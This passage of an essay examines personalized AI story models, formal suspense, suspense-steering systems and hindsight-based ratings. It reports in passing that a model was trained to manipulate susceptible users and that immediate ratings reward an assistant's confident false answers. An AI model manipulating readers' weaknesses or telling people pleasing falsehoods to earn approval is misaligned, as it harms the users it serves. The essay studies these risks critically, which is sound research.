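They tested the story models on seven simulated readers, including a literary editor who dislikes melodrama and a children's librarian who wants a warm, reassuring ending. A language model played each reader, first making the choices and then judging stories for 500 new prompts. The table shows how often it preferred the personal model's story, leaving out comparisons without a clear winner.

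| Compared with | After 100 choices | After 500 choices |
|---|---|---|
| An equal mix of the 16 experts | 64.3% | 76.1% |
| The equal mix, given written principles inferred from the reader's choices | 44.0% | 52.6% |
| A model trained separately on each reader's choices with DPO | 36.1% | 49.0% |

The personal models reflected different tastes. In comparisons between stories of similar length, the librarian preferred the story by the librarian's model to the one by the editor's model 54 times out of 55. The editor preferred the story by the librarian's model only 5 times out of 49.

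But no real reader judged any of these stories. In the only human test, one of the researchers judged picture captions while playing two roles. Simulated readers also apply a fixed description consistently, whereas a real person may want a comforting story one day and a thriller another.

### What a model could learn about a reader's weaknesses

A system that learns what a reader enjoys can also learn what she finds hard to resist. Suppose a woman whose mother has recently died keeps choosing stories about forgiveness. The stories may help her, or she may be unable to stop reading them and feel worse afterwards. The method would estimate the same weights from her choices in both cases and give her more of these stories.

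Engagement poses a similar problem. The engagement scale that Shen and colleagues used gives its highest score to a story that holds readers throughout and makes them want to know what happens. A reader who can't leave a mystery unresolved might be assigned a high engagement weight, and a model tuned to that weight might exploit the habit. Shen and colleagues' empathy scale is safer, because full marks require feelings "grounded in what the characters do, say and notice."

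Merging experts is a more limited form of personalization than the training in Williams and colleagues' simulations, which taught a model to manipulate only susceptible users. Merging can only combine skills the experts already have, and none of the 16 experts specializes in flattery or cliffhangers. The mixing weights are also easy to inspect. An app could show a reader that engagement makes up 40% of her mix and let her reduce it, which would be much harder with a model trained separately on her choices.

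Written principles would be easier still for a reader to check. She could delete "prefers stories about reconciliation with a dead parent" if she didn't want an app to act on it. In the experiment, adding such principles to the equal mix worked better than the personal merge after 100 choices and nearly as well after 500. However, a company could use either kind of profile to decide which readers to target.

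Researchers could test this risk by extending Shen and colleagues' simulations to include a reader who always chooses deathbed reconciliations but is described as regretting it afterwards. If the personal model wrote more of these scenes as it was given more of her choices, it would be fitting her behaviour at the expense of what she would endorse.

### How much suspense a story can honestly create

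The economists Jeffrey Ely, Alexander Frankel and Emir Kamenica defined suspense formally in *Suspense and Surprise* (2015). Their idea is that readers feel suspense when they expect to learn something important soon. If p is the probability that a reader gives to an outcome, suspense depends on the expected variance of her next belief:

expected value of (p_next − p_now)²

Surprise depends on how far the belief has just moved, so it comes after the news, while suspense comes before it.

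Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that the mother forgave her daughter. If the next page will settle the question, the reader's belief will move to either 0 or 1, and the expected variance is 0.25. If the page will only give a hint that moves it to 40% or 60%, the variance is 0.01. If the page only describes the daughter looking for her coat, the belief won't change and the variance is 0.

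If a reader's beliefs match how often such things really happen in the storyteller's work, her starting belief determines the total of the expected squared changes in her belief, however the author spaces them. If she starts at 50%, the total is 0.25. One hint might move her to 30% or 70%, contributing 0.04, and the final answer then contributes 0.21. Spacing still matters because Ely and colleagues model suspense as growing more slowly than the expected squared change. Two moderate moments can therefore be more suspenseful overall than one large one.

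The limit helps explain what is unfair about a false scare. When a door creaks, a reader may think there is a 50% chance of an intruder, which gives a variance of 0.25, and feel suspense accordingly. If this author's creaking doors hide a cat 19 times out of 20, an accurate belief would give a variance of only about 0.05. The rest of the suspense comes from the reader's mistake about the author. Regular readers would eventually learn not to worry, but an app with a constant supply of new readers could keep using the trick.

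### Steering a story along a planned path

*Steering Readerly Dynamics* describes a system that plans suspense using three language models. One reads a story up to a given point and estimates its suspense from 0 to 100. Another, trained on human-written stories, predicts what the next score should be, and this becomes the target. The third writes six versions of the next segment, and the system keeps the one whose score is closest to the target. If the target is 48, the system would choose a version that scores 52 over versions that score 70 or 30.

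This differs from rewarding a model for maximizing suspense, because the version that scored 70 loses. Across suspenseful stories and comedy routines, the system reduced the difference from the human pattern by 12% to 35% compared with the same models without guidance. Simply telling a model to vary the tension brought no significant improvement.

A language model measured those gains, and people checked only its ratings of suspense and humour. When its scores for two suspense continuations differed by more than 20 points, most annotators agreed with it about which was closer to the human version in 82.5% of cases. Smaller differences were unreliable. The researchers didn't test whether people preferred the steered stories.

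One opening led to three different stories about a worm who lives in an apple. He fails to wave to his friends, a group of toys, and they go to look for him. All three versions end with the worm safe. In one, suspense peaks late, when a hungry bird attacks. In another, the toys drive off a sparrow and find the worm, but then a gust of wind blows the apple into some thorns, and the toys simply pull it out. The wind seems to be there mainly to raise the suspense score from 28 to 55 before the ending lowers it to 8.

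The score measures how tense the story is at one point, not whether later events justify the tension, so it can't show whether the suspense is fair. A fairer system would reassess each peak in tension after the story ends. It could check whether the danger was real, whether anyone lost anything by escaping it, and whether the reader had good reason to expect it.

Planning a reader's response isn't manipulative in itself. Novelists do it when they decide which chapter should reveal a secret, and most thriller readers would probably approve. The researchers also suggest letting writers choose between paths, which leaves the decision with a person who knows the whole story. The same system could become manipulative if a company set the target to 90 at the end of every free chapter, and more so if the company learned each reader's breaking point and adjusted the target to match.

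### Waiting before asking for a rating

A reader can't fairly judge a suspenseful detail in a story, such as a creaking door, until she knows what was behind it. Kaiqu Liang and colleagues addressed a similar problem in *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, 2025). One of their settings was a shopping assistant. A customer who asks whether a television has a certain feature may be pleased by a confident yes, so an immediate rating can reward that answer even if it is false.

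In their method, a language model first simulates what happens next, such as the customer buying the television and finding that it lacks the feature. The rater then scores the original answer in light of that outcome. Training on these hindsight ratings served customers better than training on immediate ratings, which made the assistant's answers more popular but left customers worse off.

The method would suit cliffhangers well. A model could write the next chapter before anyone rated the first, so the rater could judge whether the suspense was fair. Chai's rule of waiting for two more messages was a very crude version of this.

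Sentimentality is harder to judge in hindsight than whether a television has a feature, because the later outcome of a sad story is mostly a change in the reader's opinion. A simulated reader might not change her mind as a real one would, so a developer would need to go back to real readers.

Suppose readers give the letter 8 out of 10 immediately and 5 a week later, while the shopping list goes from 6 to 7. If a developer gives the later rating a weight of a and the immediate one a weight of 1 − a, the combined scores are

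letter: 8 − 3a
shopping list: 6 + a

The shopping list wins when *a* is above 0.5. Collecting the ratings would take a week, but a reward model could learn to predict the combined score, so reinforcement learning wouldn't have that delay.

None of the story rewards, from LitBench to RLCS, uses delayed ratings. The closest experiment is by Sathya and colleagues, whose readers rated the story's creativity again after analysing it. The median session took 4.5 minutes, so the experiment tested brief reflection, not lasting judgement. The 41 readers who raised their creativity rating had enjoyed the story less than those who kept the same rating, with average enjoyment scores of 3.25 and 4.74. But everyone rated enjoyment only once, before the analysis, so the study can't show whether reflection makes readers enjoy a story less.

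Later ratings have biases too. People who disliked a story may not come back to rate it, and readers who do return may remember only its strongest scene. Asking readers to analyse a story might also make them embarrassed about having cried, the kind of discomfort with emotion that Solomon criticized. A lower rating after reflection could therefore come from embarrassment as well as better judgement.

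An experiment could separate some of these effects by giving each reader one of two versions of a story with the forgiving letter, one that prepares for the letter and one that doesn't. Everyone would rate the story immediately and again a week later. Before the second rating, half of the readers would see an explanation of how the ending works. If ratings fell equally for both versions, readers might just be tired of letters or embarrassed by them. If they fell mainly for the unprepared version, a reward model could learn something about earned feeling from the later ratings.
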